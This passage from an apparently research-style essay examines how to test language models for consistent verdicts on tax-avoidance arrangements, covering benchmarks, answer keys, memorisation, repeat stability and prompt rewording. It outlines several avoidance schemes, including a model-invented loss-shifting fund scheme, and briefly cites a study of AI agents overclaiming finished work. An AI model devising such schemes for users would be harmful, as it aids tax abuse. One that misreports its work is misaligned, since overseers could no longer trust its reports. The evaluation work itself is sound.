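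How much predictability to require depends on who acts on the verdict. The Polish Tribunal asked for more precision when officials, rather than courts, interpret a vague phrase. An AI agent that declines to help with a plan is closer to an official. It acts before any judge has seen the case, and the user may have nowhere to appeal, so there is a fairly strong argument for holding it to a stricter standard than the Supreme Court of Canada has met.

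## Choosing arrangements to test a model on

To test whether a model meets such a standard, a researcher needs a set of arrangements. The UK panel's published opinions are the obvious source, but all except one went against the taxpayer. A fair set also needs arrangements that the law plainly accepts, arrangements that careful lawyers would disagree about, and pairs that differ in a single relevant fact. The model should not be able to recall the verdicts from its training data, and the researcher must be able to defend the answers used to mark the model.

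### Clear and borderline cases

HMRC's guidance on the UK rule contains about 30 worked examples, many based on real schemes. Each includes the facts, the taxpayer's argument, an analysis of the section 207 factors and a conclusion. The examples include acceptable and doubtful arrangements, which the panel's opinions mostly lack.

The guidance also lists choices that Parliament deliberately left open, such as giving assets to children to reduce a future inheritance tax bill, or giving up salary in return for a better pension. A model that called these abusive would be useless to an adviser. But if a test set contained only these choices and schemes like the gold one, every abusive arrangement would be complex and every acceptable one simple, so a model could get full marks by treating complexity as abuse.

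Two of the corporation tax examples help to prevent this. In both, a company deliberately brings itself within an anti-avoidance rule because the rule suits it. One concerns interest, which a company can normally deduct as it builds up. A special rule postponed the deduction until the interest was paid if a connected lender was in a tax haven. A company that wanted to choose the year of its deduction had its lender assign a tiny part of the interest to an affiliate in a haven. HMRC considers that step contrived but does not consider the arrangement abusive. The interest was a real cost, and the rule was meant to postpone the deduction.

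In the other example, a company pays £100 million for shares that tax law treats as a loan. A little over two months later, the connected company that issued the shares distributes £95 million of debentures to the buyer, and the shares fall in value to about £5 million. The buyer claims a tax loss of £95 million and argues that the distribution is not taxable. HMRC calls this abusive because the buyer has lost nothing. A model that only looks for contrived steps would judge both examples the same way.

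The guidance also has good borderline cases. In one, a company has old losses that it can set only against its own investment income. It issues shares to a profitable company in the same group and lends the money straight back, so that it earns interest to set against the losses. HMRC concludes that this is not abusive, but also sets out the argument that it is. Another comes from the *Mawson* litigation, in which a bank's leasing company bought a gas pipeline and leased it back to a seller who had already financed it. On whether the arrangement worked, HMRC won before the first two tribunals and lost before the last two. HMRC now thinks it would not have been abusive, partly because the policy behind the law was unclear at the time. Testing a model on cases like these shows how consistent its judgments are where advisers find the outcome hardest to predict.

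### Pairs that differ in one fact

HMRC warns that a slight amendment to an example can change whether the arrangement is abusive. Two examples about offshore trusts illustrate this, since one adds abnormal features to the acceptable planning in the other. HMRC also says that context might change the verdict. The anti-abuse rule might not apply to an apparently egregious arrangement if a regulator forced it on the taxpayer. The rule might apply if a minister had clearly explained the aim of a new law before the taxpayer tried to work around it. A researcher can add either fact to an existing case, keep everything else the same and see whether the model's verdict changes.

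The changed fact has to affect whether the arrangement is abusive, and it is easy to pick one that only affects whether the scheme works. The GAAR Advisory Panel (2019) considered a scheme in which a company and its two shareholders bought a second-hand offshore bond, a type of life insurance investment. One shareholder, Mr B, also sold an option for £165,000, with a 5% chance that he would have to hand over £3.3 million in government stock about a week later. He transferred the option into the bond but kept a right to cancel the transfer once he knew the result. The option expired without him having to hand over the stock, so he cancelled the transfer and kept the £165,000. The bond lost a matching amount, and the company bore the cost.

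Removing only the right to cancel would make the scheme fail, because without that right Mr B would never have received the £165,000. A model that changed its verdict might be responding only to the failure. Raising the 5% chance of loss would not help much either, because the right to cancel protected Mr B however likely the loss was.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) already provides near-identical pairs for US tax schemes, though the fact changed in each pair determines whether the scheme works. Its dataset, Shelter Check, contains 36 schemes. Of these, 29 come from the US tax authority's public register of "listed transactions" and the rest from court decisions, publicised flaws in the 2017 tax reform and a news release. Public descriptions leave out the details a taxpayer would need, so experts in tax law had to reconstruct the steps, which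 took at least nine hours per scheme.

Each file contains the relevant legal texts, the background facts, the scheme's goals and steps, and a legal analysis of why the scheme arguably reaches its goals. The analyses have 193 steps in total. Each file also includes one altered step that makes the scheme fail. In the first scheme, a foreigner owns an asset with a tax cost of $100 that is now worth $20, and the goal is for a US taxpayer to claim the $80 loss. The scheme depends on giving the US taxpayer a power over a trust, and the altered step gives that power to the foreigner instead.

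The researchers asked each question in two forms. The "viable" form asks whether a claim is potentially viable, even if it is not necessarily correct. This corresponds to the "reasonable basis" that can protect a taxpayer from penalties if they disclose the scheme. The "correct" form asks whether the claim is right. Because the two forms apply different legal standards, a model can answer yes to one and no to the other without being inconsistent.

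The test covered three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also included Meta's Llama 3.3 for comparison, an older open-weight model that does not reason at length before answering. Newer models have since replaced all four. Each cell gives the number of "viable" answers, followed by the number of "correct" answers.

| Model | Analysis steps (of 193) | Schemes, with the analysis (of 36) | Schemes, without the analysis (of 36) | Broken schemes (of 36) |
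|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 193, 166 | 36, 29 | 35, 26 | 12, 0 |
| Claude 4 | 193, 170 | 36, 33 | 35, 22 | 20, 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 185, 157 | 34, 27 | 34, 31 | 14, 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 192, 178 | 36, 33 | 36, 26 | 31, 11 |

An expert would have called none of the broken schemes viable, but even o3 accepted a third of them, and Claude 4 accepted more than half. Blair-Stanek and colleagues call this tendency to answer yes "agreement bias".

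The zeros in the last column result from how the team wrote the test, so they don't show that the models performed perfectly. At first, the models kept accepting broken schemes by assuming helpful but unstated facts. The team rewrote the altered steps to rule out these assumptions until none of the three reasoning models called any scheme correct. The team did not use Llama's answers to decide when to stop editing, and Llama still called 11 schemes correct. The team did not monitor the "viable" answers while editing, so these are better evidence, although the clearer wording probably reduced their number too. The 193s in the first column have a similar problem, because the team had revised the analyses to address the models' valid objections.

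Each broken scheme has a working twin, so the table also shows roughly how often a model told the two apart. Without the analysis, o3 called 35 of the working schemes viable and rejected 24 of the broken ones, so it was right about both twins in 23 or 24 of the 36 pairs. The same calculation gives 20 to 22 pairs for Gemini 2.5, 15 or 16 for Claude 4 and exactly 5 for Llama 3.3. Tossing a coin for every scheme would get 9 pairs right on average. Llama did worse than that, even though it accepted every working scheme and would have scored perfectly on a set without broken ones. With so few pairs, the gap between o3 and Gemini could easily be chance.

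Despite its title, the study is about whether schemes work, not whether they are abusive. The researchers also asked two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5, to invent schemes from the legal texts, background and goals in each file. One of o1-preview's schemes illustrates the difference and appears to be entirely new. A taxpayer takes the largest share in an investment fund that holds two opposite bets, one of which must lose about as much as the other gains. The fund closes the losing bet while the taxpayer's share is large. The other investors then add money, which shrinks that share, and the fund closes the winning bet later in the same tax year. The taxpayer gets most of the loss and little of the gain.

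An expert gave this scheme full marks because it works. A judge applying an anti-abuse test would then have to decide whether to disregard it, and there seems to be a strong case for doing so. A researcher also couldn't just ask a new question about abuse using the existing files. Nearly all of them describe schemes that the US authorities had already objected to, so the set would contain almost no acceptable arrangements.

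### The answer key

A researcher doesn't need to know which verdict is right to count how often a model changes its verdict. But checking whether the model can tell abusive arrangements from acceptable ones requires an answer key, and answer keys vary widely in quality.

Shelter Check has a fairly reliable answer key for its broken schemes because they were designed to fail. It has no comparable key for whether the original schemes are "correct". The expert analysis establishes only that each one arguably works, and many such schemes would lose in court. Claude 4 called 22 of the original schemes correct and Gemini 2.5 called 31, but these counts don't show which model was more accurate.

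An expert graded all 72 invented schemes from 0 to 3 to provide a reference, reserving the top grade for schemes that worked legally, met their goals and took account of basic commercial reality. Eleven of o1-preview's 36 schemes and seven of Claude 3.5's received the top grade. The researchers then asked the newer models to grade some of the same schemes and measured how closely each model's ranking matched the expert's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.48, and Claude 4 scored 0.30. Agreement between o1 and a human grader had been 0.89 on an easier task, comparing one proposed step with the known original.

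Rank agreement doesn't measure how generous a grader is. Claude 4 never gave a 0 and graded half the schemes higher than the expert did, but a generous grader can still put schemes in the right order. The answer key also consists of a single expert's grades. If another tax lawyer would have ranked the schemes differently, some of the models' apparent error is ordinary professional disagreement.

Court judgments make a more reliable answer key, and *Taxation Perspectives from Large Language Models* (Choi, Suh and colleagues, 2025) uses them to build a benchmark called PLAT. Korea adds a penalty when someone fails to file or pay tax properly, unless the taxpayer had a "justifiable reason". The statute does not define that phrase, so courts have interpreted it case by case. They decide whether to excuse the taxpayer's failure, and need not consider an arrangement's purpose. PLAT therefore tests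 a vague standard in tax law that is close to abusiveness but separate from it.

The team searched a legal database and narrowed about 20,000 judgments to 2,800 that discussed justifiable reasons. From these they chose 100, half of which upheld the penalty. They used o3 to extract the facts and both sides' claims. A tax professional then spent 30 to 40 minutes on each case, checking that the extract contained enough information and no invented facts, matched the court's decision, and did not reveal how the court ruled.

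Models could answer "lawful", "unlawful" or "don't know". The team defined precision *P* as the share of answered cases that a model got right, and recall *R* as the share it answered at all. They combined the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The best models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 0.79, but o3 answered every case and got only 65% right, and Gemini answered 95% and got 68% of those right. Guessing at random on every case would give a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4.1 was right in 66% of the cases it answered, but its F1 was 0.65, slightly below random guessing, because it declined to answer about a third of the cases.

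Accuracy without the "don't know" option is easier to interpret. It ranged from 53% for o3-mini to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 50% for guessing. With 100 cases, a guesser can easily score ten points above or below 50% by chance, so the models near the bottom may have had no ability to predict these verdicts. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do much better.

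Choi and colleagues also divided the cases into 36 easy ones, where a settled rule gives the answer, and 64 hard ones that depend on the taxpayer's circumstances. When o3-mini answered, it was right in 85% of the easy cases and only 31% of the hard ones, far worse than guessing. This may be because it upheld nearly every penalty. If courts had upheld the penalty in 30 of the easy cases and 20 of the hard ones, a program that always answered "lawful" would score 83% and 31%, almost the same as o3-mini.

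However, the division into easy and hard cases is partly circular, because the team drew it up after examining which cases several earlier models, including GPT-4o and o1, tended to get right or wrong. Those two models then did much worse on the hard cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were not among the models examined, did slightly better on the hard cases than on the easy ones. Researchers should choose borderline cases that people find difficult. Selecting them from one model's mistakes will make that model appear unusually weak on them.

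### Cases the model may already know

A model may give the right verdict because it read the verdict during training. Blair-Stanek and colleagues looked for signs of this by removing one step from a scheme and asking the models to supply it. Even the best model did so perfectly only slightly more than half the time, and they concluded that the models had memorised little. But a verdict is easier to remember than a method. A model might know that the authorities object to a certain kind of trust without knowing how to set one up. To keep the schemes out of future training data, the team published only 5 of the 36 and offers the others to qualified researchers under an agreement. This also keeps the full set from people who want to design tax schemes.

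UK panel opinions are public, so a model may recognise them. Changing the names achieves little, because the published versions are already anonymous and a model is more likely to recognise details such as gold bullion and an employee benefit trust than "Mr X". A better disguise also changes the asset, the sums and the order of the facts, but it has to preserve every legally relevant fact. In Mr B's case, for example, these include his right to cancel and the date, which determines which law applies.

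The wording of an opinion can also reveal the verdict. The panel called the people behind Mr B's scheme the "Scheme Protagonists" and described the scheme as a "packaged deal". A description that copied these phrases would test whether the model recognises disapproval. Even a neutral summary tends to include the facts the decision-maker found important, so someone who has not seen the verdict should edit the final version.

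To check the disguise, a researcher can give the model both the original and the altered description. If accuracy falls on the altered cases, the model may have been relying on memory, although a disguise that changed a relevant fact would also lower accuracy. New cases avoid most of this difficulty. HMRC published the July 2026 opinion on 25 August, so it cannot be in the training data of a model whose data ended before then, though the researcher still has to turn off web search.

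### A small UK set

Ten arrangements are enough to show how these requirements fit together.

| Arrangement | Published answer | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold bullion reward for directors | Not reasonable | Typical of the decided cases |
| Second-hand bond and option | Not reasonable | Exploits no specific gap in the law |
| Director's loan cleared through a new Guernsey company | Not reasonable | Contrast with M's loan |
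| M's loan, repaid with a subsidiary's money | Reasonable | The panel's one opinion for a taxpayer |
| Pay scheme using dual payments (July 2026) | Not reasonable | Too recent for many models to recall |
| Shares treated as a loan | Abusive | Contrived step and an unreal loss |
| Interest partly assigned to a tax haven | Not abusive | Contrived step but a real cost |
| Circular loan to use old losses | Not abusive | HMRC gives arguments on both sides |
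| Pipeline sale and leaseback | Not abusive | Complex, and judges disagreed on whether it worked |
| Salary given up for a pension | Not abusive | Plainly acceptable |

The two directors' loans are almost a natural pair. Both taxpayers wanted to avoid the charge on a company's unpaid loan to its owner. According to Tax Journal's *GAAR close company loan scheme*, the sole director in the Guernsey case owed his company around £1.8 million. He set up a new company, which issued about £2 million of shares to nominees who held them for him, and he did not pay for the shares. The new company's value depended on money he had yet to pay in, and the GAAR Advisory Panel (2020) called the resulting repayment artificial. M repaid his loan with money that a subsidiary had lent him.

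A model that accepts M's loan and rejects the Guernsey scheme may be reacting to the word "Guernsey" or to the nominees. To find out, the researcher could move the new company to England and leave the other facts of the scheme unchanged. The verdict should probably stay the same. In another version, the director pays £2 million in cash for the shares, so that the new company has real value. That should make the arrangement look less artificial, but no published opinion addresses whether it would be enough.

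Experts have to supply the answers for such altered cases. The researcher could give the disguised facts to several tax advisers separately and ask each whether the arrangement is reasonable, and whether anyone could reasonably think so. If the advisers disagree, the answer key should record the disagreement instead of a majority verdict, because disagreement matters under the double reasonableness test. The panel may state that it cannot reach a view on the information available, so advisers and models should have that option too.

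Published answers marked "reasonable" or "not reasonable" come from the panel, which does not consider every part of the section 207 test. Those marked "abusive" or "not abusive" are the view of HMRC, which is a party to any dispute, although the panel approves its guidance. HMRC's *Part D notes on amendments to 31 March 2017 GAAR guidance* (2020) explain that nearly all the examples first appeared in April 2013 and that much of the law behind them has since changed. The prompt should therefore include the tax provisions in force when the taxpayer acted, because a model that correctly applies today's law could otherwise lose marks.

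Duplicates are another problem, because they make the set look larger without testing anything new. For example, the panel issued three notices about the second-hand bond, one each for the company, Mr B and the other shareholder. The employment schemes that dominate the panel's work raise a milder version of the same problem, so the table includes only two reward schemes for directors or employees.

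A model that answers "abusive" to everything is perfectly consistent. If a researcher counts "not reasonable" as "abusive", it also scores 96% on the panel's opinions, because the panel found most arrangements not reasonable. A model that judges 90% of abusive arrangements and 90% of acceptable ones correctly would be expected to score only 90% on the same opinions. On the ten cases in the table, half of which are acceptable, the first model scores 50% and the second still averages 90%. The first model scores zero on pairs whose verdicts should differ.

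For this reason a researcher should report two figures, the share of abusive arrangements that the model judges abusive and the share of acceptable ones that it judges acceptable. The constant model, which calls every arrangement abusive, scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The panel's record can hardly measure the second figure, because it contains only one acceptable case and every model therefore scores either 0% or 100%.

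Reporting both figures also helps predict how a model will perform in use, where abusive arrangements may be much rarer than in a balanced test set. Suppose advisers submit 1,000 arrangements to an AI agent, 20 of them abusive, and the agent catches 95% of the abusive ones and clears 90% of the others. It will refuse 19 abusive arrangements and 98 acceptable ones, so more than four in five of its refusals will be mistaken.

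Ten cases are enough to show that a model always gives the same answer, but each verdict then changes the overall score by ten percentage points. If a model clears about 90% of acceptable arrangements, measuring that rate to within six percentage points takes roughly 100 of them. If each needed as much work as a Shelter Check scheme, that would be 900 hours of expert time. Summarising decided cases takes much less work, as Choi and colleagues found, but Britain has very few published decisions in which the taxpayer won.

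## Asking the same question many times

In the simplest test of consistency, a researcher sends a model identical text about one arrangement many times and counts the verdicts. Each request has to start a new conversation so that the model's earlier verdicts aren't part of its prompt.

Repeat stability for a single case is

*s* = (runs that return the most common verdict) / (all runs).

If a model calls an arrangement "abusive" in 14 of 20 runs, its repeat stability is 70%. With only two possible verdicts, the figure can't fall below 50%. If 70% is the model's true rate, two advisers who submit the same arrangement will get different verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which concerns decisions about remedies, treats this kind of variation as arbitrariness and measures it on the same scale as unequal treatment of different groups.

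### Five hundred questions from split appeals

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, two of the three researchers behind Shelter Check, have run this test on legal questions, though not on anti-abuse rules. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), they started from 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge dissented. They left out short decisions, which tend to be decided on procedure, and long ones, which are hard to summarise. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one for each side's best arguments. It also changed the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data. Each question ended by asking which party should prevail.

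The researchers asked three leading models of 2024 each question 20 times. They set the temperature to 0 and chose the other available settings to make the answers as repeatable as possible. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 verdicts were not all the same. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 53 of the 500 questions (10.6%), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini 1.5 on 252 (50.4%). They also tested o1, an early reasoning model whose temperature OpenAI had fixed at 1, on a sample of 50 questions. It was unstable on 14 of them (28%), which suggests that it was steadier than GPT-4o even though it sampled at random.

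One of the least stable questions concerned a Colorado law that withheld the names of people facing traffic and alcohol-related charges from anyone who wanted to send them advertising. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery programme challenged it as a restriction on free speech. GPT-4o's repeat stability on this question was 60%, Claude 3.5's was 55%, and Gemini 1.5's answers split exactly evenly. The law had to be "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. The models upheld it in some runs, finding that it met this standard, and found in the others that it did not.

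A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite verdicts on the same question. The expert found the legal analysis sound in all of them, and the verdicts differed because the answers gave the arguments or interests different weights. This inconsistency is harder to fix than ordinary error, because a supervisor who read only one answer from a pair would have no reason to object to it.

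The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, which is under 5% of the set but more than the 11 or 12 expected if their instability were unrelated. The correlations between their stability scores were also low, at 0.12 to 0.18. A researcher therefore can't assume that if one model gives unstable answers about an arrangement, another will too.

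The verdicts matched the real outcome 53.9% of the time for GPT-4o, 52.9% for Claude 3.5 and 46.4% for Gemini 1.5. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme treat these differences from 50% as statistically significant, with a margin of about one percentage point. But that margin treats all 10,000 calls as independent, and the 20 answers to one question are usually the same. If only the 500 cases are counted as independent, the margin is about four points, and none of the three models is clearly different from a coin toss. This is understandable, since the judges disagreed too. Still, Claude 3.5 gave steady verdicts on nearly nine questions in ten while having little or no ability to predict the courts' decisions.

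### How many runs to make

The number of unstable questions depends on how often the researcher asks. A verdict that a model returns 5% of the time will appear at least once in 20 runs with a probability of 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), so more than a third of the time the researcher will see 20 identical answers and miss it. To have a 95% chance of seeing a verdict that occurs with probability *q*, the researcher needs

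*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*)

runs, rounded up.

| How often the model returns the rarer verdict | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 299 |

For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, many questions had a stability just under 100%, so some others probably scored 100% only because the rarer verdict never appeared.

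Studies that report how often all the answers agreed are hard to compare for the same reason. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of a system that returns one label 90% of the time. Three runs of that system will be unanimous 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43% of the time.

Repeat stability also overstates a model's consistency when there are few runs. A model that picked between two verdicts at random would average 69% over five runs and 59% over 20, because one verdict usually comes out ahead by chance. Counting how many pairs of answers differ avoids this. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, and if they split 14 to 6, the two answers differ in 84 of those pairs, or 44%. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction of this kind. In one comparison, the correction reversed the ranking of two models by how much their verdicts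 depended on the wording of the prompt.

Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate for any single case. A result of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 88%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. Twenty runs are enough to show that a model's answers vary on a case like the pipeline sale and leaseback, but too few to give an adviser reliable odds.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

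At temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score, but the scores can still change slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the first sum is rounded back to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

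Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, found that identical requests can get different scores mainly because providers' servers process many users' requests together in batches of varying size. Many people instead blame processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. The size of a batch affects how the server divides up its calculations, and so the order in which it adds numbers. A request's scores can therefore change slightly with how many other people are using the service. An adviser who submits an arrangement on a busy Monday morning and again on Sunday night might get different verdicts for this reason alone. Researchers should spread repeated runs over several days, because runs made within the same minute may share the same conditions.

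The company asked an open-weight Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the engineers forced the server to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a version of this fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Somebody who runs an open-weight model can apply the fix and accept the slower speed, but a customer of a commercial service has to rely on the provider to apply it.

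Fixing the seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, doesn't prevent rounding differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the sampling but not the arithmetic.

Most rounding differences are harmless. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), they have a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. So rounding matters most when two continuations are almost equally likely, such as "the restriction is necessary" and "the restriction is broader than necessary". Reasoning models write more before they answer, which gives small differences more opportunities to grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that rounding differences in the early tokens can lead such a model to a different chain of thought.

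More recent models also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers and repeated each comparison ten times, at temperature 0 and with the model version fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed. Two models from the same company can therefore differ greatly in stability, although this study did not test legal questions.

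Removing the randomness would not meaningfully settle a close case either, because the verdict can still depend on how the question is phrased. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of one Qwen model from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the variation due to the wording of the prompt rose nearly fivefold.

### Results from newer models

The models in the 500-question study are now several generations old. The closest newer test is in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). They used 15 split appeal decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland; the American ones come from the 500-question set. They mainly studied how far an advocate's arguments sway a model, but they also gave the models only the facts and the central legal question, and recorded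 how often each model returned its more common verdict. They tested most models at two levels of reasoning.

| Model | With more reasoning | With less or none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94% | 88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5-nano | 86% | 72% |

The version with more reasoning gave more consistent verdicts in six of the ten pairs tested, including the pairs for all three large commercial models. Magistral Small, a small reasoning model, scored lowest at 71%, while its non-reasoning counterpart scored 88%.

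These two studies give little evidence that newer models are steadier on hard legal questions, although they may be. The older study reports how often a model was unanimous, while the newer one reports average stability. Claude 3.5 was unanimous on 89.4% of the 500 questions, and its stability on the others was between 50% and 95%. Its average was therefore between 94.7% and 99.5%, which includes Claude Sonnet 4.5's 97%. GPT-4o's average was between about 78% and 98%, which includes GPT-5.1's 93%. The comparison is rough because the newer test used different cases and left out the arguments. Suttle and Lillis also do not report how many runs each case received, and a small number would have inflated their scores.

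An average also doesn't show how the instability is distributed across cases. If GPT-5.1 had a stability of 93% on every case, two people with the same case would get different verdicts 13% of the time. If it always gave the same verdict on 86% of cases and split evenly on the rest, the average would still be 93%, but two people with the same case would get different verdicts only 7% of the time. People would also be much better off in the second situation because an adviser could learn which cases were doubtful.

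Other recent results come from narrower legal tasks. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked models 30 questions about ten contracts, three times in each of four request formats. Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers differed 6 times out of 90 within one format and 9 times out of 90 within another. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model divided 50 court judgments into separate legal issues twice, using the same settings, temperature 0 and a fixed seed. The two divisions matched for only 30 of the judgments. Variation at that stage could easily affect an anti-abuse verdict, because one run might treat the purpose of a relief as a separate issue and another might never discuss it.

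The way a researcher extracts verdicts can make them appear less stable. Suttle and Lillis asked for the winner's name on the last line, and occasionally the name contradicted the reasoning above it. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the software could not read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts until he required a fixed format.

### What carries over to abusive arrangements

No published experiment appears to have asked a model repeatedly about section 207 or any other general anti-avoidance rule, so the evidence has to come from these related questions. The instability rates in the 500-question study are probably higher than they would be for a typical arrangement, because the researchers chose cases on which judges had disagreed. They also told o1 to present both sides' arguments with equal strength, which would have made the questions even more balanced. An adviser who describes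 a plan to an AI agent will not usually add an equally strong case against it.

Easier legal questions seem to get steadier answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) put 77 questions from the American law school admission test, which have fixed answers, to several models five times each. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of them. (Five runs would usually miss an answer that a model gives 5% of the time, so the true stability may be a little lower.) A very small model, with 7 billion parameters, did so on only 22%. A good model would therefore probably give nearly the same verdict every time on the gold scheme or on giving up salary for a pension, and its verdicts would vary, if at all, on cases like the circular loan to use old losses.

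Even on an easy case, a model can give the same verdict every time and be wrong. When the stronger models missed a law school question, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times. In the contract study, one model gave the same answer in all 12 runs on 24 of the 30 questions, and three of those answers were wrong. Another did so on 25 questions, and four of those answers were wrong.

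The expert's finding about weights is the part of the 500-question study that applies best to section 207, which assigns no weights to its factors. A non-legal study also found that disagreement was concentrated at particular boundaries between categories. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 incomplete pieces of work by AI agents eight times each, and gave the same answer all eight times for 91.1% of them. In 43 of the other 69, the disagreement was over whether the agent had claimed to have finished or had merely failed to mention the gap. Questions about degree are likely to produce more variation than yes-or-no questions. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model set-ups rated moral responsibility on five-point and seven-point scales, ten times per condition. The median share of the most common rating was between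 63% and 84%, depending on the question.

The double reasonableness test complicates this, because an arrangement is not abusive under section 207 if reasonable people disagree about whether it is reasonable. If a model calls an arrangement reasonable in some runs and unreasonable in others, and both answers are sound, it should answer "not abusive" almost every time. Its answers about abuse would vary on more contrived schemes, where the runs differ about whether anyone could reasonably defend them. A researcher can check this by asking both questions about the same ten arrangements, which takes 1,180 calls at 59 runs per question for each arrangement.

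The results would also show where to look for other kinds of inconsistency. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, the same moral scenarios repeatedly, then altered the text. Within each model, the scenarios whose verdicts had varied when the text was unchanged were the most likely to get a different verdict after it was altered.

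## Rewording the question

Two advisers with the same client are unlikely to type the same prompt. Even if a model always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, it could call the client's arrangement abusive for one adviser and not abusive for the other. Researchers measure rewording robustness by rephrasing a question and counting how often the verdict changes.

No published experiment appears to have done this with a general anti-avoidance rule. The closest evidence concerns ordinary meaning, which is what a word in a legal text would mean to ordinary speakers. American judges often rely on it, for example to decide whether "landscaping" includes installing a trampoline. A dispute about whether a purchase of gold is "artificial" is similar, because everyone may agree on the facts but disagree about whether the word covers them. If a model's verdict on "landscaping" depends on how the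 question is phrased, its verdict on "artificial" may well do so too. The comparison is weaker for "abusive", whose statutory definition depends on the purpose of the tax rules.

### Asking chatbots what a word means

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed that courts use language models to help interpret contracts. One of their examples was a prenuptial agreement that depended on when a divorce petition "is filed". A spouse might file a petition, withdraw it and file another a few years later. Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to Davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and asked which filing counted. According to *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026), the model assigned a probability of 94.72% to "second" and 0.68% to "first". Arbel and Hoffman presented the method as a cheap aid for courts with few resources,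 and did not suggest that models replace judges.

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, took up the idea the same year. In *Snell*, a contractor wanted his insurer to cover a claim about an in-ground trampoline he had installed, under a policy that covered "landscaping". The court decided the case without settling what the word meant. In a separate opinion, Newsom reported that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had both answered yes when asked whether installing such a trampoline is landscaping, which matched his own impression.

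In *Deleon*, a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and his sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" anyone. Judge Newsom asked three models ten times each for the ordinary meaning of that phrase. The answers differed slightly, but they consistently required tangible force, such as holding or tying someone. Because all thirty answers came from the same question, they show how stable the models were under repetition, but not how they would have answered if asked whether a gunman physically restrains a cashier by threatening her.

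Grimmelman and colleagues object that this method has a reliability gap and an epistemic gap. The reliability gap is that small changes to the prompt, the settings or the model can reverse the result. They compare the method to a survey with a single respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The epistemic gap is that even a perfectly consistent answer may not measure what a word means to people. Rewording a question tests only for the reliability gap.

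### One scenario in nine forms

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of rewording in this field. It used 138 scenarios about insurance claims, which Waldon and colleagues had written for a 2023 survey of 1,338 native English speakers in the United States. About 30 people judged each scenario and answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide". In 84 scenarios, most respondents thought the claim was covered, and in the other 54 most thought it was not.

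The researchers tested the scenarios on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and on 14 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, including several sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Some of the open models were trained only to predict text, while others were also trained to follow requests ("instruction tuning"). None of the 15 models reasons at length before answering, so the results are weak evidence about the models people use now.

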